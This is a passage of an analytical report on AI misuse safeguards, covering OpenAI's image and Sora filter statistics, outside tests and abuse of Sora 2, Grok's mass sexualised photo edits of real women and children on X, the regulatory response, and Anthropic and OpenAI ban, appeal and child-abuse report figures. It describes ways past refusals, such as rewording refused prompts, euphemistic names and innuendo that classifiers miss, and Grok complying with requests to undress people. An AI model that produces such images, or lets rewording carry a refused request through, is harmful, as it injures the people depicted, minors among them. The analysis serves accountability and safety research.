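OpenAI chose all these prompts to be difficult. For Sora 2, it ran them through a version of the model built to comply with any request, so that there would be prohibited videos for the filters to catch. The 22% rate of rule-breaking images in the Images 2.0 test therefore can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users make such images.

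*DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) gives an older figure for ordinary use. OpenAI's systems flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that early DALL·E 2 users had downloaded or shared publicly, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags, or fewer than 15 violations per 100,000 images. But these users were a selected group, and the figure excludes any violations the systems missed.

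A system can catch a smaller share of prohibited images and still let fewer through. Thinking mode caught a smaller share than standard mode, but about 0.8% of its images were prohibited and undetected, compared with 0.9% for standard mode. It generated fewer prohibited images because OpenAI had trained it to turn harmful requests into safe pictures.

Comparing figures between cards can be misleading. In April 2026, 0.87% of the standard Images 2.0 test images were prohibited and undetected. In September, 1.09% of prompts to the newer model, Sunburst, led to a prohibited image, but OpenAI also retested Images 2.0 that month and its figure was 1.64%. OpenAI did not explain the change in the Images 2.0 figure, which could come from different prompts, grading or safeguards. Sunburst did better when both models faced the same prompts, although the difference was not statistically significant.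 Sora 2's percentages are shares of prohibited and harmless videos, not of all prompts, so they measure something different.

The lack of figures for harmless requests also matters, because a system that refused everything would score perfectly on the Images 2.5 test. The September results are somewhat reassuring, since Sunburst blocked fewer of the hard prompts than Images 2.0 did and answered more of them with safe images. But they do not show how often either model refuses harmless requests, such as one for a birthday card.

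### Outside tests of Sora 2 and its misuse

Rubinson and Chomnalez asked Sora 2 for videos promoting 20 false claims that were circulating in autumn 2025. The analysts left out claims about named officials, which Sora was supposed to refuse. If Sora refused a prompt, they reworded it up to twice. They got 16 videos, 11 of them on the first attempt. One showed a Moldovan election official destroying ballots, and another showed a Coca-Cola spokesperson withdrawing the company's sponsorship from the Super Bowl.

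OpenAI had reported catching 95.5% of prohibited political persuasion, but the two results are compatible. A filter for political persuasion would have little basis for blocking a fake soft-drink announcement, and detecting that the announcement is false requires checking the news. OpenAI told NewsGuard that its policies prohibit misleading people through impersonation, scams or fraud, and that it acts when it detects misuse.

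The Anti-Defamation League's test used 50 hateful or extremist prompts. Sora 2 refused 30, Google's Veo 3 refused 10, a model from the company Hedra refused two, and the first Sora refused none. The first Sora was still available, so users could choose it instead of Sora 2.

OpenAI seems to fix weaknesses that outsiders find. Sora 2 refused several prompts that the League had reported after testing the first Sora. On 10 October 2025, NewsGuard got a likeness of Volodymyr Zelensky by asking for "Ukraine's wartime chief", but the same trick failed on 15 and 16 October. Such fixes show that OpenAI can respond quickly, but they also make old test prompts a poor guide to how a system handles new ones.

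Researchers at the campaign group Ekō opened Sora accounts as teenagers and reported in *OpenAI’s Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist, and harmful content* (2025) that they had made 22 harmful videos, including school-shooting role-plays and a girl snorting drugs. They also reported that the app recommended antisemitic and racist videos within minutes of signing up. The tests showed that the protections for teenagers could fail, but did not measure how often. They also showed that a video app needs safeguards on what it recommends as well as on what it makes, because one person's video can reach many teenagers who never asked for it.

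Some people have used Sora 2 in similar ways outside of tests. Within a week of its release, videos of lifelike children in what looked like sexualised toy advertisements had reached TikTok, according to WIRED's *People Are Using Sora 2 to Make Disturbing Videos With AI-Generated Kids* (2025). The makers used innuendo, such as toys that squirted "goo", which is harder for a classifier to recognise than nudity. Starting in mid-October, one account on X posted dozens of AI-generated clips of women and girls being strangled, according to 404 Media's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Floods Social Media With Videos of Women Being Strangled*.

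In OpenAI's own test, its filters did worst on violence, catching 95.1% of prohibited prompts. If live prompts were about as hard as the test prompts, someone who tried to make 20 prohibited violent videos would get about one through. Trying again takes little effort, so a persistent user could fill an account with such videos unless OpenAI also acted on repeated blocked attempts.

People also made fake videos of US immigration raids. In a reply published by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, *OpenAI responds to concerns about Sora’s alleged generation of dehumanising ICE raid*, the company said that deceptive content "requires an ecosystem-wide effort" and pointed to its watermarks, signed records and enforcement. These measures mostly take effect after the video exists, and the watermarks and records depend on viewers and social networks noticing them.

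### Why Sora closed

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would discontinue Sora. The app and website closed on 26 April, and OpenAI scheduled the API to close on 24 September, according to *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. A spokesperson cited focus and growing demand for computing power in a statement to Engadget (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026). Sora used a great deal of computing power, and its downloads had fallen 45% by January, according to Axios (*OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, 2026).

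OpenAI did not give safety as a reason for closing Sora, and its other decisions that month do not suggest that safety was the reason. TechInformed reported that OpenAI allowed longer videos through the API on 12 March, and on 23 March, a day before the announcement, the company was still promoting videos made from photos of family and friends. The closure is therefore poor evidence that misuse had become unmanageable, and it does not show that the safeguards worked. Critics quoted in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* complained that companies seem to change course for business reasons rather than because of harm, and that Sora's effects would outlast the app. The app ran for just under seven months, and OpenAI's published catch rates for it date from launch day.

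## Grok's image editing on X, December 2025 and January 2026

While Sora was still running, Grok's image tool produced abuse on a far larger scale. Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, which is under the same ownership as the social network X (formerly Twitter). Anyone who mentioned Grok's X account, @Grok, in a reply could get a public answer in the same thread. In the last days of 2025, many users discovered that it would edit photographs to undress the people in them.

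### From launch to restrictions

In August 2025, xAI added a "Spicy Mode" for adult content to Grok's website, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European nonprofit AI Forensics. During December, X users increasingly asked Grok to undress people. X gave users a feature for altering real photos on 29 December, according to The Independent, and requests reportedly peaked at 199,612 on 2 January.

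Users could get Grok to sexualize photos of people with plain requests, without a jailbreak. An AFP report carried by LexisNexis gives "put her in a bikini" and "remove her clothes" as typical prompts. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), an earlier AI Forensics report, describes teenagers who posted pictures of themselves with innocent requests, such as to appear as a ballerina. Under one such post, other users asked Grok to put the girl in a tiny bikini, then in an explicit sexual pose, and Grok complied each time.

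In late December, Grok's account posted an apology for sexualised images of two girls. By 3 January it had also posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards", according to *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026). The chatbot writes the account's posts, so they are weak evidence of what xAI's staff knew or were doing.

X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January, 11 days after the launch. On 14 January it added technical restrictions on undressing people, which it said would stop anyone from using the Grok account to create intimate images of people.

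### Estimating the number of images

The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. It took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok produced between 29 December and 9 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. An OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, then classified each image by whether it was photorealistic or sexualised and how old the person looked, Red Hot Cyber reported. Examples ranged from people in see-through swimsuits to explicit scenes with visible bodily fluids, so the "sexualised" category was much broader than pornography.

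The model put 12,995 images in the sexualised category, as a table published in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* records. CCDH scaled this up to all the images Grok had made:

4.62 million × 12,995 / 20,000 ≈ 3.0 million.

Because the random sample is so large, the sampling error in the total is only about 30,000 either way (a 95% margin). The model's mistakes could cause a much larger error. If it wrongly labelled an extra 5% of all images as sexualised, the estimate would be about 230,000 too high.

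The estimate for children is less certain because it depends on only 101 images in the sample. Scaled up in the same way, they give about 23,000 sexualised, photorealistic images of people who appeared to be children. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. False positives also matter more in such a rare category. If the model wrongly put one in a thousand of the other images into it and nobody corrected the error, 20 of the 101 would be mistakes. The 23,000 figure is the middle of the range, and CCDH's category is not a legal one, although Vergnolle (2026) writes of "at least" 23,000 child abuse images in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. CCDH estimated separately that Grok had made about 9,900 cartoon-style images of children.

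CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the prompts, and it did not determine whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Its total of 3 million therefore includes an unknown number of images of invented people and of users who asked for pictures of themselves. One person could also appear in many images, so the total is not a count of victims.

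Bouchaud had collected a different 20,000 images, without filtering for content, and used Google's Gemini to describe them.

| | Bouchaud, for AI Forensics | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 25 December to 1 January | 29 December to 9 January |
| What was counted | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | Photorealistic sexualised images |
| Share of sample | 53% | 65% |
| Estimated total on X | None | About 3 million |
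| Children | 2% of images showed someone who looked 18 or younger; 30 images (0.15%) showed young women or girls in minimal attire | 101 sexualised images (0.5%) |

The two percentages measure different things. Minimal attire refers only to clothing, so it includes a man in swimming trunks but not a clothed woman in a sexual pose. Half of Bouchaud's eight days also came before the editing feature launched, while CCDH's period covers the launch and the surge that followed. Most of the images behind the 2% figure for young people did not show them in minimal attire. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and found similar proportions, but a check that small could miss an error of several percentage points. Bouchaud did not estimate a total for X and warned against generalising beyond the collection.

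Other counts varied even more. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts over nine days, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The detection company Copyleaks found about one nonconsensual sexualised image per minute on 31 December in the stream it monitored, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. CCDH's estimate averages 190 sexualised images per minute, but it covers all of Grok's images on X and includes sexualised images regardless of consent.

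The reported peak of 199,612 requests also looks low beside CCDH's figure of 4.6 million images in 11 days, or about 420,000 a day. Either the count covered only some kinds of request, or many requests produced more than one image. Together these figures support the conclusion that Grok made millions of sexualised images, but they do not show how many were abusive.

### How a reply became an attack

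Someone who uses an ordinary "nudification" app has to find the app, upload a photograph and send the result to other people. On X, the photograph, the editing tool and the audience were in the same place. Grok posted its edits publicly by default, often directly below the original picture.

Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok and found that 95.3% were replies. In 97.5% of the replies, the person calling on Grok was not the author of the original post. These figures cover all mentions, at least a quarter of which asked for images, so they do not give the exact share of edits that used other people's pictures. But only 6% of the images showed recognisable public figures, which suggests that most of the people depicted were ordinary users or minor influencers.

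Anyone reading a thread could see that a request had worked and copy it, which probably helped the practice spread. The New York Times reported that within a few days the images outnumbered whole collections of sexualised deepfakes on other websites. Some edits were also meant to degrade people in ways that measuring how much clothing they had on would miss. Indicator reported that Grok added a swastika bikini to a photograph of a Holocaust survivor.

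### Missing, weak and late safeguards

Some of the failures were basic. Grok accepted requests whose wording made the purpose obvious, such as one to replace a Nazi flag with that of Islamic State. It also edited pictures of children, some of whom looked younger than five. OpenAI had already banned such edits to realistic photographs. No comparable rule worked reliably on Grok, and xAI either did not check the finished images or used a check that missed a great deal. Outsiders can see only the images that got through, so they cannot tell whether xAI lacked a filter, had switched one off or had set it too loosely, or how many requests Grok refused.

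X had no effective check on consent either. A user who posted a photograph had not agreed to let strangers edit it, and X could have limited edits to the person who posted the picture. This would have blocked the easiest form of the attack, which was editing a photo directly from another user's post, though someone could still have uploaded a classmate's photo and edited that.

In its risk reports under EU law, X named generative AI as a significant source of risk but did not mention Grok. AI Forensics lists X's measures as proactive detection of prohibited content, labels for manipulated media, and digital fingerprinting, which matches uploads against known abuse images. These measures were better suited to older kinds of abuse. A newly generated picture has no fingerprint on file, and labelling it does not help a woman who objects to its existence.

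X was also slow to remove content. Bouchaud found that most of the sampled content was still available on 2 January. CCDH later reported that 29% of the sexualised images of minors remained online, despite X's restrictions.

X held users responsible. A spokesperson quoted by TechSpot said that X removes illegal content, permanently suspends accounts and works with the police, and that people who prompt Grok for illegal material face the same consequences as people who upload it. Musk had said much the same on 3 January, and xAI's terms make users responsible for what Grok generates. Punishing users is reasonable and may deter some of them, but it happens after the images are published, and it treats Grok as only a host for other people's pictures, although xAI's model made them. AI Forensics argues that xAI could have foreseen the misuse because Grok worked as intended and users didn't have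 to bypass any safeguards. xAI had also signed a voluntary EU code that commits developers to identifying risks from child abuse material and nonconsensual intimate images.

### Tests of the January restrictions

Limiting the tool to paying users reduced access, but Futurism noted that subscribers could still use it to undress people in images. AI Forensics found that verified users had made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all afterwards. If those users had kept up their old rate, the number of images would have fallen by about 78%. Payment also makes users easier to identify, which may discourage some of them, but it meant X was charging for access to a tool it knew people were abusing.

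Later measures seem to have had more effect on X itself. By 13 and 14 January, fewer than 10% of the images in AI Forensics' sample showed people in minimal attire, down from about half. The change in users or fading interest could explain some of the fall, but a drop this steep suggests xAI had added working filters. If so, xAI could have blocked many of these edits within days, and probably before launch.

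The restrictions were much weaker on Grok's website and app, which could make far more explicit images and videos than Grok on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. It also found synthetic images of people it suspected were minors, which it reported to French regulators. AI Forensics does not explain in its brief how it chose the conversations, so the result is not a rate for all users. But the result does show that Grok could still produce such content, and AI Forensics was still able to get sexualised images of people from it on 20 January. Indicator reported that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse material, had linked the standalone app to sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

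The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Reuters testers also got sexualised images from Grok after stating that the people shown had not consented. This failure is particularly serious because a filter normally has no way to detect a lack of consent, but here the testers had stated it in the prompt. Months after the January changes, the deepfake expert Henry Ajder told IBTimes UK that Grok and X had made some changes but were still below the standard of other mainstream tools.

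### Investigations in Britain, the EU and California

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and India ordered X to review the chatbot's technology and governance, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. Investigations elsewhere have taken much longer.

Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later (Ofcom, 2026). Its questions included whether X had updated its risk assessment before making a significant change to the service, and whether it had removed illegal images quickly. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

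Ofcom could investigate X, where other people saw Grok's images, but not the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. In a February update, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Online Safety Act covers search services, services that publish pornography, and services on which users share content with each other. An image that a chatbot makes without searching the internet generally falls outside the Act unless it is pornographic or users can share it with other users of the chatbot. Ofcom was considering a narrower case against xAI over age checks for pornography.

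Other British rules cover part of this gap. On 3 February the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, began investigating X and xAI, including whether they had built in safeguards against harmful edits of people's images. On 6 February it became illegal to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one. That offence applies to the person who makes the request, even if nobody else sees the result.

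Ofcom announced that it would test X and Grok in February and March using accounts it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that investigators found some accounts without age verification could reach pornography on X. This problem was not directly related to the Grok reports, and X fixed it. On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content, setting aside the duties specific to children without making findings on them. It had reached no provisional decision on the remaining case and planned another update before the end of the year.

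Even a finding against X might not lead to a block. Ofcom can begin the court process for a blocking order only while a service is still breaking its duties, so a company can avoid an order by fixing the problem after the harm has happened, according to *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a parliamentary committee. Griffiths suggested letting Ofcom seek orders pre-emptively and giving it a power to demand interim action in urgent cases, which would have been useful in the first week of January.

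On 8 January, the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. On 26 January, it opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says the inquiry will cover how X handled the risks of adding Grok to its service in the EU. An official said at the time that X's new measures had not convinced the Commission, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X*. On 3 December, Vergnolle still treated the outcome as open and called the case a "critical stress test" for the law. AI Forensics points out that in January the Act did not cover Grok's own website and apps; the UK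 also had a gap.

California's attorney general opened an investigation into xAI on 14 January. In March, a class action in a California federal court alleged that people had used Grok to manipulate images of apparent minors, IBTimes UK reported.

### The EU ban on "nudification" systems

The EU has since added a ban to the AI Act that applies to the AI system itself, wherever people use it. The ban was passed in an amending law called the Digital Omnibus and began to apply on 2 December 2026. It covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and images or video that show an identifiable person's intimate body parts or sexually explicit acts without that person's consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

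Under the ban described in *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (Law Society of Ireland, 2026), companies may not sell or offer a system whose purpose is to make such material, or one that lacks reasonable safety measures to prevent it. The ban also covers people and organisations that use a system to make the material. The requirement for safety measures matters most for a product like Grok, because xAI can truthfully describe it as a general image editor. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of adequate safeguards.

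It is less clear how good these safeguards must be. No filter catches everything, and a regulator will have to decide whether a company that blocks, for example, 95% of attempts has done enough. The Commission published draft guidelines on the ban and invited comments until 8 January 2027. Many of the images from January showed women in bikinis, which may not count as showing intimate body parts. AI Forensics had warned that laws limited to sexually explicit images miss much of the harm, such as an edit that removes a Muslim woman's hijab. A company could therefore comply with the ban and still allow some of the requests that made Grok notorious.

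National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. People can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. App stores are often the main way people find such apps. On the ban's first day, the Commission also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they were keeping the apps from spreading through their services.

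Enforcement started slowly. The week before, 81 members of the European Parliament had warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for it. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudification websites on 3 December.

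## Account bans, appeals and child-abuse reports

X threatened to permanently suspend people who misused Grok. Anthropic applies the same penalty to people who misuse Claude, and has published the number of bans, appeals and overturned bans for each half-year since July 2024. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also publish how often they report child abuse material. All these counts have risen steeply, which could reflect more misuse, more users or better detection.

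### Anthropic's ban figures

The table combines Anthropic's February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 reports. The percentages follow from its rounded totals.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals as share of bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
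| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

In early 2026, Anthropic banned nearly eight times as many accounts as in the previous half-year, or about 63,000 a day. It gave no reason for the rise.

Growth in use probably explains much of the rise in bans. Anthropic's revenue rose 14-fold, from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). Bans rose 16.5-fold over the same year, so bans per dollar of revenue rose by only about 18%. Revenue is a rough guide to the number of users, because free accounts bring in nothing and existing customers may spend more.

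Anthropic also bans people for reasons other than harmful use. Its 2025 reports mentioned only the Usage Policy, but those from 2026 add its consumer and commercial terms and its policy on supported regions. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic complained that companies from places such as China were still getting access, for instance through subsidiaries elsewhere. Someone banned under the regional policy may have used Claude only for harmless tasks, such as tidying a spreadsheet. The wider list of rules can't explain the jump in bans alone, since it also applied to the 1.45 million bans of late 2025, but Anthropic may have begun enforcing some of those rules much more strictly.

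The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), points to regional checks and accounts opened in bulk by black-market sellers as reasons for the increase in bans. One seller with a script could account for thousands of bans. But the share of bans leading to an appeal stayed at about 3.5%. It should have fallen if throwaway accounts made up most of the increase, because few sellers would bother to appeal for an account they could replace in minutes. Either bulk accounts were already a large part of the total in 2025, or their owners do appeal, or the increase includes many real users.

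In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic estimated that customers whose use broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) puts total revenue for those months at $33.2 billion, so these customers paid roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Some of them were clearly large customers. The estimate includes breaches of commercial terms, so it does not measure harmful use.

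According to the filing, Anthropic expanded its detection and enforcement in August and September 2026. That was too late to affect the 11.4 million bans, but it could raise the next total even if users behave no worse. Anthropic warned investors that its estimate might change as it finds activity it had missed, and that some users return through replacement accounts. A ban total therefore counts some people more than once and leaves out those Anthropic has not caught.

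### How many bans were mistakes

The success rate of appeals against Anthropic's bans tripled in early 2026. Bans may have become less accurate, or the staff who handle appeals may have become more lenient. A single faulty rule could also have banned thousands of people whom the company then reinstated together.

Neither the old rate nor the new one measures the share of bans that were wrong. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, or 0.37% of the total, which is a reasonable minimum for its mistakes. If bans that were never appealed were wrong as often as appeals succeeded, there would have been about 1.2 million mistakes. That is probably too high, because innocent users have more reason to appeal. However, some innocent users will have lost their appeals or given up, and people can appeal more than once, so the 398,000 appeals may have come from fewer accounts.

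Bulk accounts could also hide a high error rate among real users. If, for illustration, 10 million of the banned accounts belonged to bulk sellers and none of those bans was overturned, the 42,000 mistakes would be 3% of the other 1.4 million.

In April 2026, Anthropic's automated safeguards wrongly suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, according to OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026). The suspension stopped dozens of people from working. The notice did not explain which rule Belo had allegedly broken, and the only way to respond was through a Google form, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude*. Belo later regained access, and the suspension turned out to be a false positive, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation,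 Claims CTO And Issues Warning*.

The same month, Anthropic suspended Peter Steinberger, creator of the AI agent OpenClaw, over "suspicious" activity. It reversed the decision a few hours after Steinberger's post about it went viral, according to dev.ua's *Anthropic temporarily bans OpenClaw creator from accessing Claude*. Belo's complaint had also spread widely. Two cases can't show that publicity gets a ban overturned, but they give users without an audience reason to wonder whether it does.

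Other complaints are harder to judge. In *I was banned from Claude for scaffolding a CLAUDE.md file*, a developer called hugodaniel describes having one copy of Claude write instructions for another, then pasting the second copy's errors back to the first. Hugodaniel guesses that the safeguards mistook this for something hostile. 新智元 reports that a subscriber lost an appeal over an October ban without learning which rule the ban was based on, and that another user lost an account 15 minutes after opening it, before sending a message. If the second story is accurate, Anthropic must have acted on something other than the user's prompts.

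Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes people who lost access immediately after uploading a Russian passport for an identity check. One was living in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude. The company's regional policy lists places rather than nationalities, and some people with Chinese passports passed the same check. Anthropic did not comment, so the cause is unknown. OpenAI's users have made similar complaints. In the forum thread *Sudden OpenAI Account Ban with No Explanation*, a user describes having several appeals rejected without a reason.

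Outsiders hear only the user's side of these stories, and someone rightly banned for fraud can also complain in public. But vague ban notices make the appeal statistics hard to interpret. A user who does not know the charge can hardly answer it, so a failed appeal is weak evidence that the ban was right.

Meduza quotes one notice that refers to "a large number of signals" from automated systems and says that staff reviewed them. Spending one minute on each of 63,000 bans a day would take about 130 people working eight-hour shifts. That is feasible, but a minute is little time to understand an unfamiliar business. Anthropic's investigators study some organised groups in far more depth, but they could do so for only a tiny fraction of the bans.

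Anthropic says banned users can still log in to appeal, export their data or delete their accounts, though it may restrict the export depending on the violation. This reduces the damage from a mistaken ban, but the user still cannot use Claude while the appeal is pending.

### Recognising known and new abuse images

Companies handle child sexual abuse material differently from other violations. They report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse, which reviews the reports and sends them to the police.

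Software can recognise known abuse images by hash matching. It converts each uploaded image into a short code, called a hash, and compares it with a list of hashes from images already identified as abuse. A company can therefore check uploads without keeping a collection of illegal images. Anthropic's *CSAM Detection and Reporting* explains that the company checks images against NCMEC's list.

An ordinary hash changes completely when a single pixel changes, so someone could defeat it by cropping or resaving the file. Companies therefore use perceptual hashes, which record the broad visual pattern of an image. Meta's PDQ, for example, produces a code of 256 ones and zeros. Resaving a photograph changes only a few of them, and the software counts any code close enough to one on the list as a match. Allowing larger differences catches more heavily edited copies but also matches more unrelated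 pictures. Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly* describes PDQ and other tools, including PhotoDNA, which Microsoft helped to develop, and a Google service for known abuse videos, but notes that not all companies use such tools. Apple developed its own version but dropped its plan to use it after criticism.

Hash matching cannot recognise new images, so companies use classifiers for those. A classifier may have to estimate a person's age and decide whether a picture is sexual, so it will make mistakes that hash matching avoids, such as flagging a family's beach photo. ROOST, which provides an open-source moderation tool called Coop, treats a hash match as a strong signal and sends images without a known hash to a Google classifier. Suspected material from either route goes to specially authorised reviewers, who can file a report.

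Anthropic used hash matching before it added a classifier. In the year to March 2025, it reported 859 images through hash matching and was still looking for a suitable way to detect new material. Its January 2026 report mentions both methods. Both cover only Anthropic's own services, and its cloud partners do their own screening. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a separate Google classifier that blocks suspected abuse images in requests to Claude. Anthropic's totals may therefore miss some of the abuse that people attempt with its models.

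### Reports to NCMEC

OpenAI made 947 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2024. OpenAI says the number rose 79-fold, to 75,027, in the first half of 2025. It then rose 69%, to 126,597, in the first half of 2026, according to the company's *Trust & transparency*.

The number of reports does not show how many offenders or victims there are, because OpenAI may file several reports about one user or image. It also files supplementary reports when it has more information about a serious case. One report can contain several images or videos. In early 2026, the reports covered 126,226 pieces of content, some of which may have been the same picture found in different accounts.

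Several changes multiply together to produce such totals:

reports = users × images per user × share of images that are abusive × share caught × reports per image caught.

The 79-fold increase in reports is good evidence that OpenAI was sending NCMEC and the police far more material to deal with, but poor evidence that users became more abusive. Suppose OpenAI had four times as many users, each sending five times as many images, and caught and reported four times as large a share of the abuse. Reports would have risen 80-fold without any change in how often an image was abusive. These multipliers are invented, but none is outlandish for a young product that adds image features and hires more reviewers.

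Anthropic reported 421 pieces of content in the second half of 2024, 613 in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second half. For the first half of 2026, it counted reports instead of pieces of content. It made 15,079 reports and broke them down for the first time.

| Category, January–June 2026 | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Known images found by hash matching | 12,614 | 83.7% |
| New material found by a classifier | 2,018 | 13.4% |
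| Grooming, enticement, trafficking or imminent risk to a child | 193 | 1.3% |
| Not explained (the categories do not add up to the total) | 254 | 1.7% |

Anthropic's report for early 2025 mentions only hash matching, which found 613 pieces of content. A year later, hash matching alone led to 12,614 reports, about 21 times as many, although the comparison is rough because one figure counts pieces of content and the other counts reports. The new classifier therefore cannot be the main reason for the increase. Revenue grew 14-fold over the same period, so growth in use could explain most of the increase. The rest could come from each user sending more images, a longer list of hashes or more abuse.

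OpenAI's total for early 2026 was about eight times Anthropic's. The companies have different numbers of users, and OpenAI runs popular image generators as well as a chatbot, so the gap doesn't mean that ChatGPT is eight times as attractive to abusers or that OpenAI is eight times as vigilant.

### What the EU's common format adds

The Digital Services Act also requires online services to publish regular reports on how they moderate content, using standard spreadsheets. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* describes their contents. Companies break down their own moderation decisions by type of illegal content or broken rule, detection method and restriction applied. They also report complaints and disputes that go to an outside settlement body. The files must stay public for at least five years, and companies may publish corrected versions.

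Such a breakdown would show some of what Anthropic's worldwide ban total doesn't, such as how many accounts the company closed for fraud. OpenAI's public overview gives no worldwide total for bans or appeals, so the EU reports are especially useful in its case.

The two reports use the same form, but their numbers are not directly comparable. OpenAI's report covers ChatGPT, its search feature, custom versions of ChatGPT, a developer forum and the first Sora throughout 2025. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only certain features of Claude.ai, from May to December, and notes that the format is "not always suitable" for such a service. It also includes web addresses that an outside search provider blocked on Anthropic's instructions. Neither report covers users outside the EU.

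OpenAI's counting rules make its figures easy to misread. If it removes a post and closes the author's account, it counts two actions for one piece of content. It counts warnings as suspensions, so its suspension figure includes people who never lost access. It sorts users' reports by the violation the user alleged, even when its reviewers found a different one or none.

OpenAI also calculates its median response times in an unusual way. The figure for a broad category is the median of its subcategories' medians, regardless of how many cases each contains. If one subcategory had 10,000 cases with a median of one hour and the only other had ten cases with a median of 99 hours, the broad category would show 50 hours. OpenAI publishes these rules, so careful readers can allow for them. But Anthropic does not explain on its Transparency Hub whether its ban total includes accounts blocked at registration.

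### Denominators and error estimates

The companies could make their totals much more informative by also publishing the denominators and how often their decisions were wrong. They already have the logs needed to calculate most of the denominators below, but estimating the error rates would take more work.

| Published count | Useful denominator | Useful error estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | Active accounts and new registrations, with bans split by rule | Share of a random sample of bans that fresh reviewers find wrong |
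| Appeals | Banned accounts that appealed at least once, by month of ban | Share of rejected appeals that a second reviewer would accept |
| Hash matches | Images checked | Share of matches that reviewers reject, and share of altered test images missed |
| Classifier reports | Images checked, with uploads separate from generated images | Precision from human review, and recall estimated from sampled images |

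A small sample of bans would be enough for an audit. If reviewers examined 1,000 random bans from early 2026 without seeing the original decision and found 20 mistakes, the estimated error rate would be 2%, give or take about one percentage point. That would mean about 230,000 wrongful bans, a far more precise estimate than a range from 42,000 to 1.2 million. Anthropic should sample bulk registrations separately, so that thousands of easy decisions do not hide a high error rate among real customers. An outside auditor would make the result more credible, since a company has an interest in finding few errors.

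Undetected misuse is harder to estimate because it is rare. If one account in 10,000 is abusive, a random sample of 1,000 accounts has about a 90% chance of containing none. Reviewers would do better to sample a larger share of the open accounts that look somewhat suspicious than of the others, then weight the results to represent the whole service.

A company could distinguish growth in abuse from better detection by keeping one measurement fixed. Every six months, it could publish the number of matches per million uploaded images against both its current hash list and its list from, say, January 2025. The old list would gradually become less relevant as new images circulated, but a rise in its match rate could not come from a longer list or more users. The company could similarly run an old version of a classifier on a sample of recent images.

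Publishing a total for each rule, or an error rate months later, would do little to help people evade the safeguards, though companies may worry that it would. Revealing exact thresholds or the signals behind a ban might help attackers.

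## Investigations of organised misuse, 2024 to 2026

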